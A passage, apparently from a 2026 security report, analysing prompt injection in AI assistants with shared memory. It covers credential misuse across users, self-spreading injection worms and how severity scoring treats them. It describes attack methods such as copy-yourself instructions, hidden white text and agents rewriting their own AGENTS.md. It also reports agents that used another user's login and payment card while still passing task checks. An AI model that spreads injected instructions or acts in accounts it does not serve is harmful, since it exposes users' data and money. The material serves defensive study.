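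Partitioning, filtering, and checking the results could each block the disclosure on their own. Filtering and checking the results both require every entry to have a correct owner, while partitioning requires the software to choose the right partition when it saves an entry. None of them determines how to handle a summary that combines several people's notes. Lin and colleagues require a separate check on such summaries that covers every entry used to produce them.

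Developers also make mistakes in applying such checks. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) found that a program called AgentMemory failed a test of whether it kept users' memories apart. A later bug report identified a shared search function that did not filter by which agent was asking, so searches through it were unprotected even if the filter worked everywhere else.

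*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measured failures of this kind in a memory service as it stood on 30 May 2026. Of 192 test requests, 164 were for items that the requesting agent should not have received. Searching by meaning returned the forbidden item in 43.9% of these cases. Fetching the item by its identifier, with a key belonging to the whole customer organisation, returned it every time. The search also missed 14.3% of the items that the agent was allowed to see. In 80 further tests, no data leaked between separate groups of agents.

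These rates show that data can be disclosed without any text from an outsider. They do not measure how often ordinary work would cross the boundary, because the requests were designed to test it.

A user can also deliberately extract other people's data from a pooled memory by asking carefully chosen questions. Lin and colleagues describe an attack called ADAM, which uses each answer to estimate what else the memory contains and then adapts the next question. This attacker does write text for the model, but he could not extract other people's entries if an ownership check kept them out of the context.

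### Whether agents use someone else's password

A disclosed note is more serious when it contains login details, because the assistant can use them to act as the account's owner. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies how often this happens when nobody is attacking. In its example, an assistant serving Bob finds Alice's airline login in a shared memory and changes Alice's flight instead of Bob's.

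The experiments used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 fictional users. So and colleagues separated three events. Exposure (E) means that another user's login details enter the context. Behaviour (B) means that the agent acts in that user's account, and state (S) means that the account ends up changed. The overall chance of a changed account is then

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

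The vertical bar means "given that", so the middle term is the chance that an exposed agent misuses the login. The stages multiply as in Xie and colleagues' formula for stored injections. The formula assumes that an agent can enter someone else's account only with login details from its context, and that only such an entry can change the account. Both assumptions hold in AppWorld, but the second would fail in a system where users can edit one another's data.

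When So and colleagues put 763 past logins in one store and retrieved five notes for each task, the notes included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. This exposure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 ways of writing and searching the notes. Only partitioning the store by user removed it.

The agents rarely acted on these notes. DeepSeek's model used another user's login in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they appeared as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 runs. These results are reassuring about mistaken actions, but the passwords could still leak because they were in the context, which is where an injection like EchoLeak's gets its data.

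For a harder test, the researchers then took an otherwise accurate memory and replaced the user's login for one app with someone else's valid login. Some versions presented this login as a record, under a heading in the user's voice that said the agent could use the details directly. Others presented it as a note about an earlier session. The table shows in how many of 35 runs each model acted in the wrong account.

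| Model | Record, no owner named | Record, owner named in a tag at the end | Session note, no owner named | Session note, owner named in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

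With the unlabelled record, every model misused the login in at least 80% of runs, and the other user's account changed in 4 to 15 of the 35 runs. So and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that follows such a record is arguably doing as it was told, since the heading presents the login as the user's own. The only warning is that the username does not match the user's name. When they put the correct login next to the wrong one, DeepSeek's misuse fell from 31 runs to one and Sonnet's from 31 to none.

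The last two columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the notes name an owner. Across these tests and an earlier set of tasks, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1 of 305. The effect also appeared when the usernames were phone numbers, so it does not depend on matching a name to a similar username. But when memory contained only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with session notes that named the owner.

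A general instruction to use a stored login only if it belonged to the person being served was much weaker. With the unlabelled record, which gave the agents no owner's name to check against, misuse fell from 31 runs to 13 for DeepSeek but only from 31 to 25 for Sonnet. In *PiSAs*, a benchmark for agents that serve several users, Gupta (2026) also concludes that such systems need privacy protections beyond those the study tried.

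Agents that entered the wrong Gmail account mostly read the other person's mail and changed nothing, so the third term of the formula, which counts account changes, understates the disclosure. Tests of whether the agent completed its task could also miss the problem. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's access. In one of these, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

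The harder test by So and colleagues was designed to isolate the effect of wording, not to estimate how often real assistants misuse passwords. It used one simulated environment and mostly template-written notes. Real memories are messier, and real services may ask for a second login step. The low rates with naturally retrieved notes are probably a better guide to ordinary use, although a real memory could easily lack the login of a user who is new to an app.

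### Which disclosures need an injection

One test for separating these cases is whether the disclosure would still happen if everyone who wrote to the store were honest. EchoLeak would not have happened if all the writers had been honest. The employee was entitled to read both the email and the internal files, and Copilot needed access to both to do its job. Each retrieval met Lin and colleagues' condition, so none of *MemLeak*'s ownership checks would have stopped it. Tighter permissions would only have reduced what the attacker could take.

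The disclosures in *MemLeak* and the memory service would happen even if the model ignored every injected instruction, because a missing or faulty ownership check would still let it receive the forbidden entries. The password errors that So and colleagues report can also occur without an attacker, although they depend on how the memory is worded as well as on what it returns.

The support agent that can look up every customer lies between these cases. Its broad access may cause no trouble for years if customers only ask about their own orders. But a stranger can use a hostile ticket to get the record of a customer he chooses. The injection exploits an existing access-control weakness, and either a model that better resists injection or a database account with narrower access could prevent the theft.

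So and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of exploitation might take little text. When the memory correctly named the owner of each login, DeepSeek and Sonnet left one user's account alone in all ten runs. After the researchers added an unverified claim to the prompt that pointed the agent to that account, DeepSeek acted in it in nine of ten runs and Sonnet in eight. When every line of a record falsely named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30. The study did not deliver these claims through an email or a ticket, where a model might trust them less. But an attacker who could write to the memory could supply a false owner, and the agent could not check it from the text alone.

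## When does an injection spread from user to user by itself?

EchoLeak did not spread beyond the employee whose mailbox held the attacker's email, because no colleague's assistant read the instructions in it. The attacker would have had to send another email to reach a second employee.

An injection spreads by itself only if the affected assistant also writes it into something that another user's assistant will read. If the email had also made Copilot copy the instructions into the employee's replies, each reply would have carried them to a new mailbox, where another assistant might have read them and done the same. Security researchers call such an attack a worm, after the programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next.

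Cross-user poisoning through a shared store does not need this condition, but it can reach only the people who share the store. A self-copying injection can spread beyond that group because every affected assistant produces new items for others to read.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe contagion with the reproduction number R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For an injection it is

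R = (assistants that read each affected item) × (share of them that take the injection in) × (average number of affected items that each of those passes on)

Suppose that eight assistants read each affected document and 40% of them save the injection. Half of those later write one affected document, and the rest write none. Each affected assistant then leads on average to R = 8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.6 more. Those lead to 2.56, and the tenth generation has about 110. If only four assistants read each document, R is 0.8 and the injection dies out. The average total number of affected assistants, counting the first, is then 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

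Even with R at 1.6, most single attempts fail. About half end with the first assistant, because it never writes an affected document. If each reader picks up the injection independently of the others, about 65% of attempts die out. But an attacker who plants ten documents in separate places has roughly a 99% chance that at least one of them keeps spreading.

The formula assumes uniform mixing, meaning that every assistant is equally likely to read any affected item. It also assumes that nobody cleans up and that the population is so large that affected items rarely reach assistants that already have the injection. All three assumptions fail in most offices. People share files mainly with the same few colleagues, so copies soon return to assistants that already have the injection, and the spread slows long before the injection reaches the whole company.

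### Three demonstrations from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built the best-known example, Morris II, and named it after a worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes its text as combining a jailbreak (wording meant to override the model's rules), an order to repeat the whole text in the output, and the harmful task. The target was an email assistant that saved incoming messages and searched them when it drafted replies. According to *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, a March 2024 post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, the assistant ran on GPT-4 or Gemini Pro. It retrieved the attacker's email and put private data and a copy of the instructions into its reply, which carried both to the next mailbox. In a second version, the assistant forwarded an image containing the instructions.

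The researchers later tested the attack on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, in one configuration, about one in five of the generated messages affected a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 hops, each passing the attack to a new assistant, the attack kept copying itself and doing its task almost 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while success fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These tests show that models of that period could copy an instruction faithfully many times, but not how many people's assistants would have retrieved it in real mailboxes.

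*Prompt Infection*, by Lee and Tiwari, demonstrated the same kind of copying between models that send each other messages within one system. A single operator may run all of those models, so this is not necessarily spread between users. *Agent Smith*, by Gu, Zheng and colleagues, simulated an "infectious jailbreak" among up to a million copies of LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images. The copies chatted in random pairs, and one doctored image in one copy's memory was enough to affect almost all of them. The formula for R also assumes random pairing in a huge population, so the simulation shows the fastest case and is weak evidence about how an injection would spread among people who mostly work with the same ten colleagues.

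### Spread through shared documents

In all three demonstrations, software passed the messages along automatically. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study from September 2026, asked whether an injection could spread when every user has a private memory and the assistants cannot contact one another at all. The only link between them is the documents that their users share. A hop from Alice to Bob works like this:

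1. Alice asks her assistant to summarise a report that contains the injection. The assistant saves the attacker's aim in her private memory, with instructions for passing it on.
2. Later, Alice asks for an unrelated document, such as a handover note. The assistant adds the aim and the instructions to it.
3. Alice gives the note to Bob, and his assistant reads it and saves the same things.

The attacker plants one document and cannot control who reads it or what they ask for later. To spread from user to user, the injection must persist in memory and make the assistant write it out again during an unrelated task.

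In the main experiments, however, the assistants relied on a web service run by the attacker. The injection instructed them to send it every new document. The service inserted a clean copy of the full attack and returned the file, so copying errors could not build up from one hop to the next. The attacker also received the documents, and between 96 and 100% of affected assistants sent at least one.

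The researchers simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, half in workplaces such as customer support and half in private life. Each person had an OpenClaw assistant, and all the assistants in a group used the same model. For each model, an AI agent under human supervision searched for wording that spread well in 12 practice groups. The researchers then kept that wording unchanged and tested it in the 36 new groups, giving the injection new aims that ranged from falsely claiming that the user prefers Coca-Cola to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

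| Model | Assistants that saved the attacker's aim | Chains that reached a second assistant | Chains that reached a fourth | Clean assistants that saved the aim after reading an affected document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

The chain lengths for DeepSeek are underestimates, because 65 of the 69 chains were probably still going when the simulation ended. After a correction for this, each DeepSeek hop had a 98% chance of leading to another, compared with 71% for Luna, whose chains usually ended well before the simulation did.

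Injections with plainly harmful aims spread less well. When the researchers used only aims such as disabling a security control or falsifying a financial record, the share of chains that reached a fourth assistant fell from 24% to 8% for Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek. The paper reports that no measure rose for any model, but its own figures show that the share of DeepSeek assistants that kept the passing-on instructions as well as the aim rose from 71% to 89%. Each group ran only once in this test, so the difference may be partly chance.

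The researchers estimated R from three larger simulations, each with 30 people and three planted documents. Assistants affected early passed the injection to an average of between 1.3 others (Luna) and 2.1 others (Kimi). The injection reached 60 to 80% of assistants with Luna and 90 to 100% with gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek, and the longest chains were eight hops. For assistants affected later, R was below 1 with every model, largely because few clean assistants remained among the 30 people, whereas the simple formula assumes a large population.

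These values are a limited guide to real offices because the researchers decided who would read which document and arranged the schedule so that the attack could reach every assistant through at least two separate documents. The number of readers was therefore an assumption, and the experiment measured how readily the assistants took in the injection and copied it. The estimates also rest on three runs per model, and one assistant that affected 19 others accounts for much of Kimi's 2.1.

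The spread was also uneven, which averages don't show. Of all the affected assistants in the large simulations, 53% affected no others, while the 20% that affected the most others caused 69% of the new cases. In one DeepSeek run, a single document written at the fifth time step directly affected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps, and 22 of the run's 30 cases traced back to it. In another, the first assistant to read a planted document ignored the injection, but the document stayed in circulation and three other assistants read it and took the injection in. Those three and the assistants they affected accounted for 25 of the 28 cases. Wiping one assistant's memory would not have stopped either outbreak, because other assistants could still have read the documents.

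### Where the chains broke

Assistants that had saved the attacker's aim to memory almost always still had it 15 time steps later, but they sometimes left it out of new documents. Across all four models, affected assistants repeated the aim in 69% of their new documents. The rate was 83 to 86% for gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek, and about half that for Luna and Kimi. When fewer documents contained the aim, clean assistants had fewer chances to come across one.

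Without the attacker's service, the injection stopped spreading much sooner. The researchers tested this unaided version only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in 30 of the groups. One planted document led 21% of assistants to save both the aim and the instructions for passing it on, compared with 71% in the assisted attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Because the models differ, the service may not explain the whole gap. In the unaided tests, the injection affected a first assistant in 38% of runs, a second in 30%, a third in 12% and a fourth in 5%.

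When an injection stopped spreading, the assistant had more often left it out than garbled it in paraphrase. At the first hop, assistants that held the full attack in memory omitted it from 32% of the documents they wrote, and at the next two hops from about 65%. The later figures come from very few documents (14 and 5 with surviving copies). Although assistants summarise most of what they read, the surviving copies were mostly intact, and 72 to 80% of them repeated the passing-on instructions word for word. However, the researchers counted only complete copies, so a document that kept the aim but garbled the instructions may appear here as an omission.

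*Share-Borne AI Virus* argues that the assistants did the copying and the service only repaired the copies. The logs partly support this. In a typical case, the assistant wrote the attacker's aim and the upload command into a new document from its own memory before it contacted the service. But the next assistant read the full, repaired text, and nobody tested whether the shorter draft would have worked as well. The paper gives no value of R for the attack without the service. The evidence that R can exceed 1 through documents therefore applies only to an attack that stops when assistants can no longer reach the attacker's server.

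### Agents that message one another

A worm can spread with less help from people if the assistants can post messages themselves. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a message in a shared channel leads an agent to edit its own AGENTS.md file. The file then loads in every session, with instructions to add the attack to whatever the agent posts in shared channels, where other agents read it. The attacks in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) also use files that agents reload, and the paper reports a worm that crosses from one kind of agent software to another with no human action.

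A busy channel is a more favourable setting for an attacker than shared documents. With shared documents, Alice's assistant passes on an injection only when she asks for a new document and somebody else asks an assistant to read it. In the large simulations, the median time between an assistant picking up the injection and passing it on was nine or ten time steps, depending on the model, mostly because assistants had to wait for their users. An agent in a busy channel can pass the injection on in its next reply, which everyone else's agent may see.

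Rewording can still slow such a worm. On one of the routes in *AgentWorm*, the agent writes the message anew each time. This makes it harder for a filter to recognise a known text, but the message also gradually loses its meaning, so the chain does not get as far. *Share-Borne AI Virus* mentions a failed attempt in *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of attacks on the reusable skill files of coding agents. *EVOMAL* also tried to spread its attack through social-media posts, but the attack never got past the first hop.

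The press also uses "AI worm" for a different kind of program. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) describes one that uses a language model to break into computers through known software flaws. It does not need an assistant to obey injected text.

### What holds spread back

An office with several kinds of assistant is probably harder to affect than the simulated groups, where everyone had the same model and the attack's wording was tuned to it. The same wording gave inconsistent results even when different companies hosted the same DeepSeek model. In the invented case with R = 1.6, R would fall to 0.8 if half the assistants ran on a model that always ignored the injection. But many employers buy one assistant for all their staff, which makes their offices more like the simulation.

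Better models raise the attacker's costs. Finding wording that spread took 109 trial runs and $1.71 in fees for gpt-oss-120b, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for Luna, which still would not deter an attacker who wanted a company's documents. These sums exclude the cost of the agent that did the searching. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs, when the attack was reaching a second assistant about 20% of the time. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, because Luna had looked at least as resistant at the same stage. Luna is only one precedent, however, and they did not try the strongest models available.

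Nobody in the simulation checked a document before sharing it. All the files were plain text, so a person who opened one could have seen the added instructions, realized they didn't belong in a handover note, and deleted them. How often people would do this is unknown, and it depends on whether they can see the text.

An attack on Copilot for Word shows how an injection can avoid both human review and paraphrase. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white letters on a white background. Copilot discards colour and font size before it reads a file, so it reads the hidden text like any other. When someone uses the document as a source for a new one, Copilot follows the instructions and copies them into the new file. This happens while Copilot writes the new document, so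 the injection does not need to be stored in memory for a later task. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March 2026, and two attempts to fix it failed. Måløy published after 144 days, with no fix in place, and withheld the text of the attack. Joos gives no success rates, so R is unknown, but it may be modest because people read far more documents than they reuse as sources.

### Whether an outbreak has happened

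OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that it had found self-replicating injections against its own models. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report, OpenAI found them in June while training GPT-5.6, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to search for weaknesses. In the simplest example, a user asks for a reply to an email from his personal trainer's office. The email contains an order to answer only in Spanish and to quote the entire message. The assistant does both, so whoever handles the reply receives the order too. Neither side would find a quoted email odd, and quoting preserves the exact wording of the order, which a paraphrase could weaken.

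OpenAI had set self-copying as one of the attacker's goals in training, so these injections were not spontaneous, although *Share-Borne AI Virus* says they "emerged". OpenAI tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and in one example "multi-hop" refers to a series of Slack messages that a single agent read, not to a chain of victims. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, adds that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls. The examples show that recent models will sometimes copy an injection into an outgoing message, but they do not include a spreading outbreak, and OpenAI reported no sign of such an attack in any real incident.

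The closest thing to a case of self-spreading injection outside the laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that Riegler and Gautam counted 506 posts there within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers. The count does not measure whether agents obeyed the injections or copied them into their own posts, and one person running a script could have written all 506. To establish that an injection spread by itself, an investigator would have to trace it through several agents, each of which had read it before passing it on.

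## How are blast radius and severity worked out?

The blast radius of a prompt injection is the set of people, data and systems that one successful injection can affect. The people who run an assistant can work it out before an attack by tracing how far an injection could get. The blast radius doesn't include how likely each harm is or how bad it would be, so deciding which flaw to fix first also requires estimating both.

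### Tracing the paths

The tracing takes four steps:

1. List every store that the assistant reads or writes, including ones that few people think of as memory, such as a mailbox or a calendar.
2. For each store, write down who can put text into it, whose assistants read it, what each of those assistants may read and do, which exit channels they have, how long the text lasts, and where copies of it go.
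3. Connect the stores. If an assistant reads one store and writes to another, anyone who can write to the first may be able to get text into the second.
4. Follow the connections from each writer whom nobody has vetted to each act that would do harm, and note whose data and accounts lie on the way.

The table shows the second step for the notes assistant whose notes 40 people share.

| | Shared notes | Each member's mailbox |
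|---|---|---|
| Who can write | The 40 members, and the authors of anything they open | Anyone who knows the address |
| Whose assistants read it | All 40 members' | The owner's |
| What each reader may do | Search its user's mailbox and send email in that user's name | The same |
| Exit channels | Email, and any web request the assistant can cause | The same |
| Lifetime | Until someone deletes the note | Until someone deletes the message |
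| Onward copies | Emails that repeat a note | Notes on a message |

The path found in the third step is easy to miss. A stranger emails the intern, whose assistant finds the message in a search and saves a note on it to the workspace. The finance director's assistant can then read the stranger's text, although the stranger never wrote to the director. Anyone who can email any of the 40 members can, in effect, write to the notes.

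Some entries in the table need qualifying. An assistant that can run commands can do whatever its user account can do on that machine, and an injection may outlast the session even if the assistant saves no notes. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on Claude's computer-use tool and on Devin, a coding agent, in which a web page got the agent to run ordinary malware. The malware then gave the attacker lasting access to the machine that didn't depend on the model.

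Exit channels can also change after they are listed. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, text in a sales form made Agentforce send customer data to a web domain on the approved list. The domain's registration had expired, and Brodt and colleagues report that an attacker could buy it for $5.

OWASP similarly tells assessors using AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents, to include every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated tasks and messages to other agents. The list can be long even for a small office. The notes assistant can email anybody, so there is no fixed limit on where copies of a note can go, and deleting the note does not recall an email that repeated it.

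### Expected victims in the three versions

Suppose the notes assistant has a 10% chance of loading and obeying the injected text in each session, and the first assistant to read the text has a 50% chance of saving it. Both figures are invented, so the comparison between the versions matters more than the totals. A victim is a user whose assistant obeys the text at least once.

If the assistant discards its notes, one session gives 0.10 expected victims. If it saves them in a private account and reads them in 30 later sessions, the chance that it never obeys a saved note is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The expected number of victims in those sessions is therefore

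0.5 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) = 0.48

This calculation is the same as the earlier one for repeated sessions, except that it combines loading and obeying into one probability. For the workspace, the result is 40 times as large.

| Version | Expected victims | Chance of at least one victim |
|---|---|---|
| Notes discarded after one session | 0.10 | 10% |
| Private notes, read in 30 later sessions | 0.48 | 48% |
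| Notes shared by 40 people, each with 30 later sessions | 19.2 | 50% |
| The same shared notes, removed after three sessions each | 5.4 | 50% |

Sharing the notes multiplies the expected number of victims by 40 but barely changes the chance that there will be any. If the first assistant saves the text, about 38 of the 40 members become victims; otherwise, none do. The expected number, 19.2, is an average of these two outcomes, so it isn't a typical result. A company that recorded only whether an incident had occurred would see almost no difference between private and shared notes.

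Removing the text after three sessions cuts the expected number of victims from 19.2 to 5.4 but leaves the chance of at least one victim at about 50%. The 40 assistants have had 120 sessions between them by then, so if the text works on them at all, at least one has very likely obeyed it.

The calculation also suggests that a defence would help more by making the text less likely to be saved than by making assistants less likely to obey it. Halving the chance of saving the text halves the expected victims, to 9.6. Halving the chance of obeying it, from 10% to 5% per session, reduces them only to 15.7, because each assistant could still obey it in any of 30 sessions. The difference nearly disappears when the chance of obeying is very low. At 0.2%, the rate at which single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's benchmark, the workspace would have about 1.2 expected victims,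 and halving either probability would roughly halve that number.

Even so, the workspace's 1.2 expected victims are nearly 600 times the figure for one session with that model, compared with 192 times when the chance was 10%. A more resistant model lowers both totals but increases the relative importance of storage and sharing. The comparison assumes that the better model still saves the text half the time, which is probably too pessimistic.

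These totals count every victim equally. Suppose instead that one of the 40 is an administrator, and that an attacker could do 100 units of harm with the administrator's access and one unit with each other member's. The expected harm is then 0.48 × 139, or about 67 units, and the administrator accounts for 72% of it (100/139). Keeping the administrator's assistant away from the shared notes would remove most of the expected harm but reduce the expected number of victims by only 0.48.

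The result depends on the value of 100, which is a judgement. If the administrator's access were worth only 20 units, the share would fall to 34%. But even without an exact value, an organisation can see that it should check the accounts with the most access first.

These totals are too low if affected assistants also copy the text into other stores. For example, with a reproduction number of 0.5, each initial victim would lead to one more on average through further copying, doubling the total in a large population.

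### Why the sessions are not independent

The figure of 0.48 is based on every session giving the attacker an independent 10% chance. In practice, an assistant will often retrieve a note about bank details if its user pays suppliers every week, while a designer's assistant may never retrieve it. The same model also tends to respond to the same text in the same way, as Wang and colleagues found when they repeated a task several sessions later.

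The next table keeps the average chance at 10% per session and changes only how the chance is distributed among the 40 assistants.

| How often the assistants obey | Expected victims after 30 sessions each | Expected victims after three sessions each |
|---|---|---|
| All obey in 10% of sessions, independently | 19.2 | 5.4 |
| Half obey in 20% of sessions, and half never do | 10.0 | 4.9 |
| One in ten always obeys, and the rest never do | 2.0 | 2.0 |

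A test of single sessions would measure 10% in all three cases, so it would not show the difference between them. To estimate the effect of storage, a tester has to run the same user's assistant repeatedly on the kind of work that user does. The middle row is probably closest to an ordinary office, because people's jobs differ but each person's requests also vary from day to day.

Variation between users also makes quick removal less valuable. In the first row, removing the text after three sessions prevents almost three-quarters of the expected harm. In the second row, it prevents about half. In the third, it prevents none, because the susceptible assistants have already obeyed the text.

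The expected number of victims is the sum of each user's chance, so linking users' outcomes changes only the spread of possible outcomes. If all 40 people use the same model, the injected wording might work on every assistant or on none. If it has a 10% chance of working on all of them and the first assistant has a 50% chance of saving it, the expected number is again 2.0, but with a 5% chance of 40 victims and a 95% chance of none. An insurer would expect much the same average claim in both cases but would need far more money in reserve when the outcomes are linked.

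Victims can also stop the attack by reporting it. Suppose one harmful act in five leads someone to delete the note immediately. A saved note would then cause five harmful acts on average before it was deleted. Since the note has a 50% chance of being saved, the expected number of victims would be at most 2.5, down from 19.2. A shared store has an advantage here, because 40 people are more likely to notice a problem than one. But the harm has to be visible. A member might notice a strange email in his sent folder the same day, while a false bank account number could go unnoticed until a supplier complains that nobody has paid.

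### Harm to another user and the number of clicks

Software companies don't usually publish an expected number of victims when they rate a flaw. In its severity table, or "bug bar", for AI products, Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the attack requires one or more clicks, the rating drops to Important. Attacks that only influence what the model writes have a separate entry.

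The entries for prompt injection don't mention how long the injected text lasts or how many people it can affect. The condition about clicks captures some of the difference between private and shared notes. The owner of a private account opened the attacker's page himself, perhaps months earlier, whereas most victims in a shared workspace never clicked on anything. On that reading, the private version would be rated Important and the shared one Critical. But a workspace with two members would get the same rating as one with 4,000.

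The false bank account number is harder to classify. The assistant reveals nothing and performs no privileged action when it copies the number into an email, so the flaw might count only as influencing the output, though the loss could still exceed that from a stolen email. Microsoft describes its ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. It rated SearchLeak Critical even though the victim had to click a link.

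When Microsoft introduced the classification in 2023, it based severity mainly on whether an attack affected anyone besides the attacker. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* excludes manipulated answers that only the attacker sees. It assigns higher severity when other users see the answer or are affected by decisions based on it. The only persistent effects it discusses are backdoors planted during training, which remain in the finished model.

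This exclusion makes sense for the pirate translation, but it requires the assessor to know where an answer goes. If a user injects a prompt into his own assistant and the assistant saves the result in memory shared with other users, the same input can affect them too. A tester who looked only at the attacker's screen would dismiss the first step of an attack like MINJA.

### Google's rewards for persistent manipulation

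Google publishes the rewards it pays outside researchers for reporting flaws. The amounts show how the company ranks different kinds of harm, though they also reflect which reports it wants. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the October 2025 rules cover attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, among other effects. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are not covered as such.

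| Effect of the attack | Maximum basic reward |
|---|---|
| Changes to a victim's account or data ("rogue actions") | $20,000 |
| Theft of sensitive data | $15,000 |
| Persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Phishing through a persistent injection that reaches other users | $5,000 |

The last two amounts come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, which calls the categories context manipulation and phishing enablement. The highest amounts apply to major products such as Search and Gemini. Bonuses for an unusually good or original report can raise a $20,000 reward to $30,000. No change to these rules in 2026 appears to have been reported.

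Google treats persistence as a separate harm, which Microsoft's table does not, but pays only a quarter as much for it as for rogue actions. The maximum reward for phishing is no higher than for persistence, even though an attack in the phishing category must both persist and cross between users.

This ranking makes more sense given that Google's panel will pay the highest reward for which a report qualifies, as SecurityWeek reports. A researcher who shows that a planted memory later changes someone's account could therefore claim the larger amount. The $5,000 would apply when he can demonstrate persistence but no further effect. The drawback is that he has to demonstrate the later harm. If he reports a planted false fact in March, and its effect depends on what the victim asks in June, he may have only the stored sentence to show.

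The rewards also depend on the product and the type of effect, not on how many users one attack reaches. The product tiers indirectly reflect the number of potential victims, because a flaw in Search might affect far more people than one in a minor product. But the tiers do not distinguish an attack the attacker must repeat for each victim from one that reaches everyone through one shared data store.

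### How CVSS treats persistence and spread

CVSS, the general scale on which SearchLeak scored 6.5, has more places to record these differences. The non-profit FIRST maintains the scale, and the current version is 4.0. The basic score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with the damage it can do. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that assessors rate the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, first for the vulnerable system and then for "subsequent systems", the others that the attack affects. Each rating is High, Low or None.

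An attack that spread from the notes assistant to users' mailboxes would count as damage to subsequent systems. But the score doesn't include the number of mailboxes affected, so a flaw that completely exposes one mailbox and a flaw that exposes 40 can both be rated High.

This is partly because the basic score is meant to cover qualities that are "constant over time and across user environments", a phrase quoted in CYRISMA's *Understanding CVSS and What's New in Version 4.0*. The software's developer can't know whether a customer will share the notes among three people or 3,000. An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances, for example by recording how much confidentiality matters on a particular system, but it has to do that work itself.

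FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) also lists supplemental measures, three of which relate to blast radius. "Automatable" records whether an attacker could automate the attack across many targets, "Recovery" records how well a system recovers afterwards, and "Value Density" records how much the attacker gains control of in one successful attack. These are much closer to the questions in the tracing procedure. However, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specifies that supplemental measures do not change the final score, so a company that prioritizes repairs by score alone will ignore them.

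CVSS also leaves room for judgement in the measures that do count towards the score. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 1.8 points higher than the US National Vulnerability Database did, so a smaller difference between two flaws' scores is weak evidence that one is more severe.

### One flaw under CVSS and AIVSS

OWASP designed AIVSS to add the features of AI agents to a CVSS score. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to March 2026. The calculation is

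uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

The formula starts from the ordinary CVSS score and adds part of the gap between that score and 10, based on the agent's features. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, including the agent's autonomy, its tools, its persistence and its interaction with other agents. T reflects whether attackers already use the flaw and is normally 0.97, the value for a flaw with a working demonstration. M reflects existing protections and ranges from 0.67 for strong protections to 1.

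One of OWASP's examples is a company agent that handles public relations and draws on a searchable database. A disgruntled employee with access to the database plants false content, and the agent leaks internal company data. The flaw scores only 5.8 (Medium) under CVSS because the attacker needs extensive privileges and the attack is complicated. Under AIVSS, the ten factors add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06. With no effective protections, the total is 8.9 (High).

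Persistence accounts for little of the increase from Medium to High, although the change seems to reflect the danger of a poisoned store. The table shows OWASP's example recalculated with different values for persistence and everything else unchanged.

| Agent's memory | Persistence factor | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Within a session only | 0.5 | 5.8 | 8.7 |
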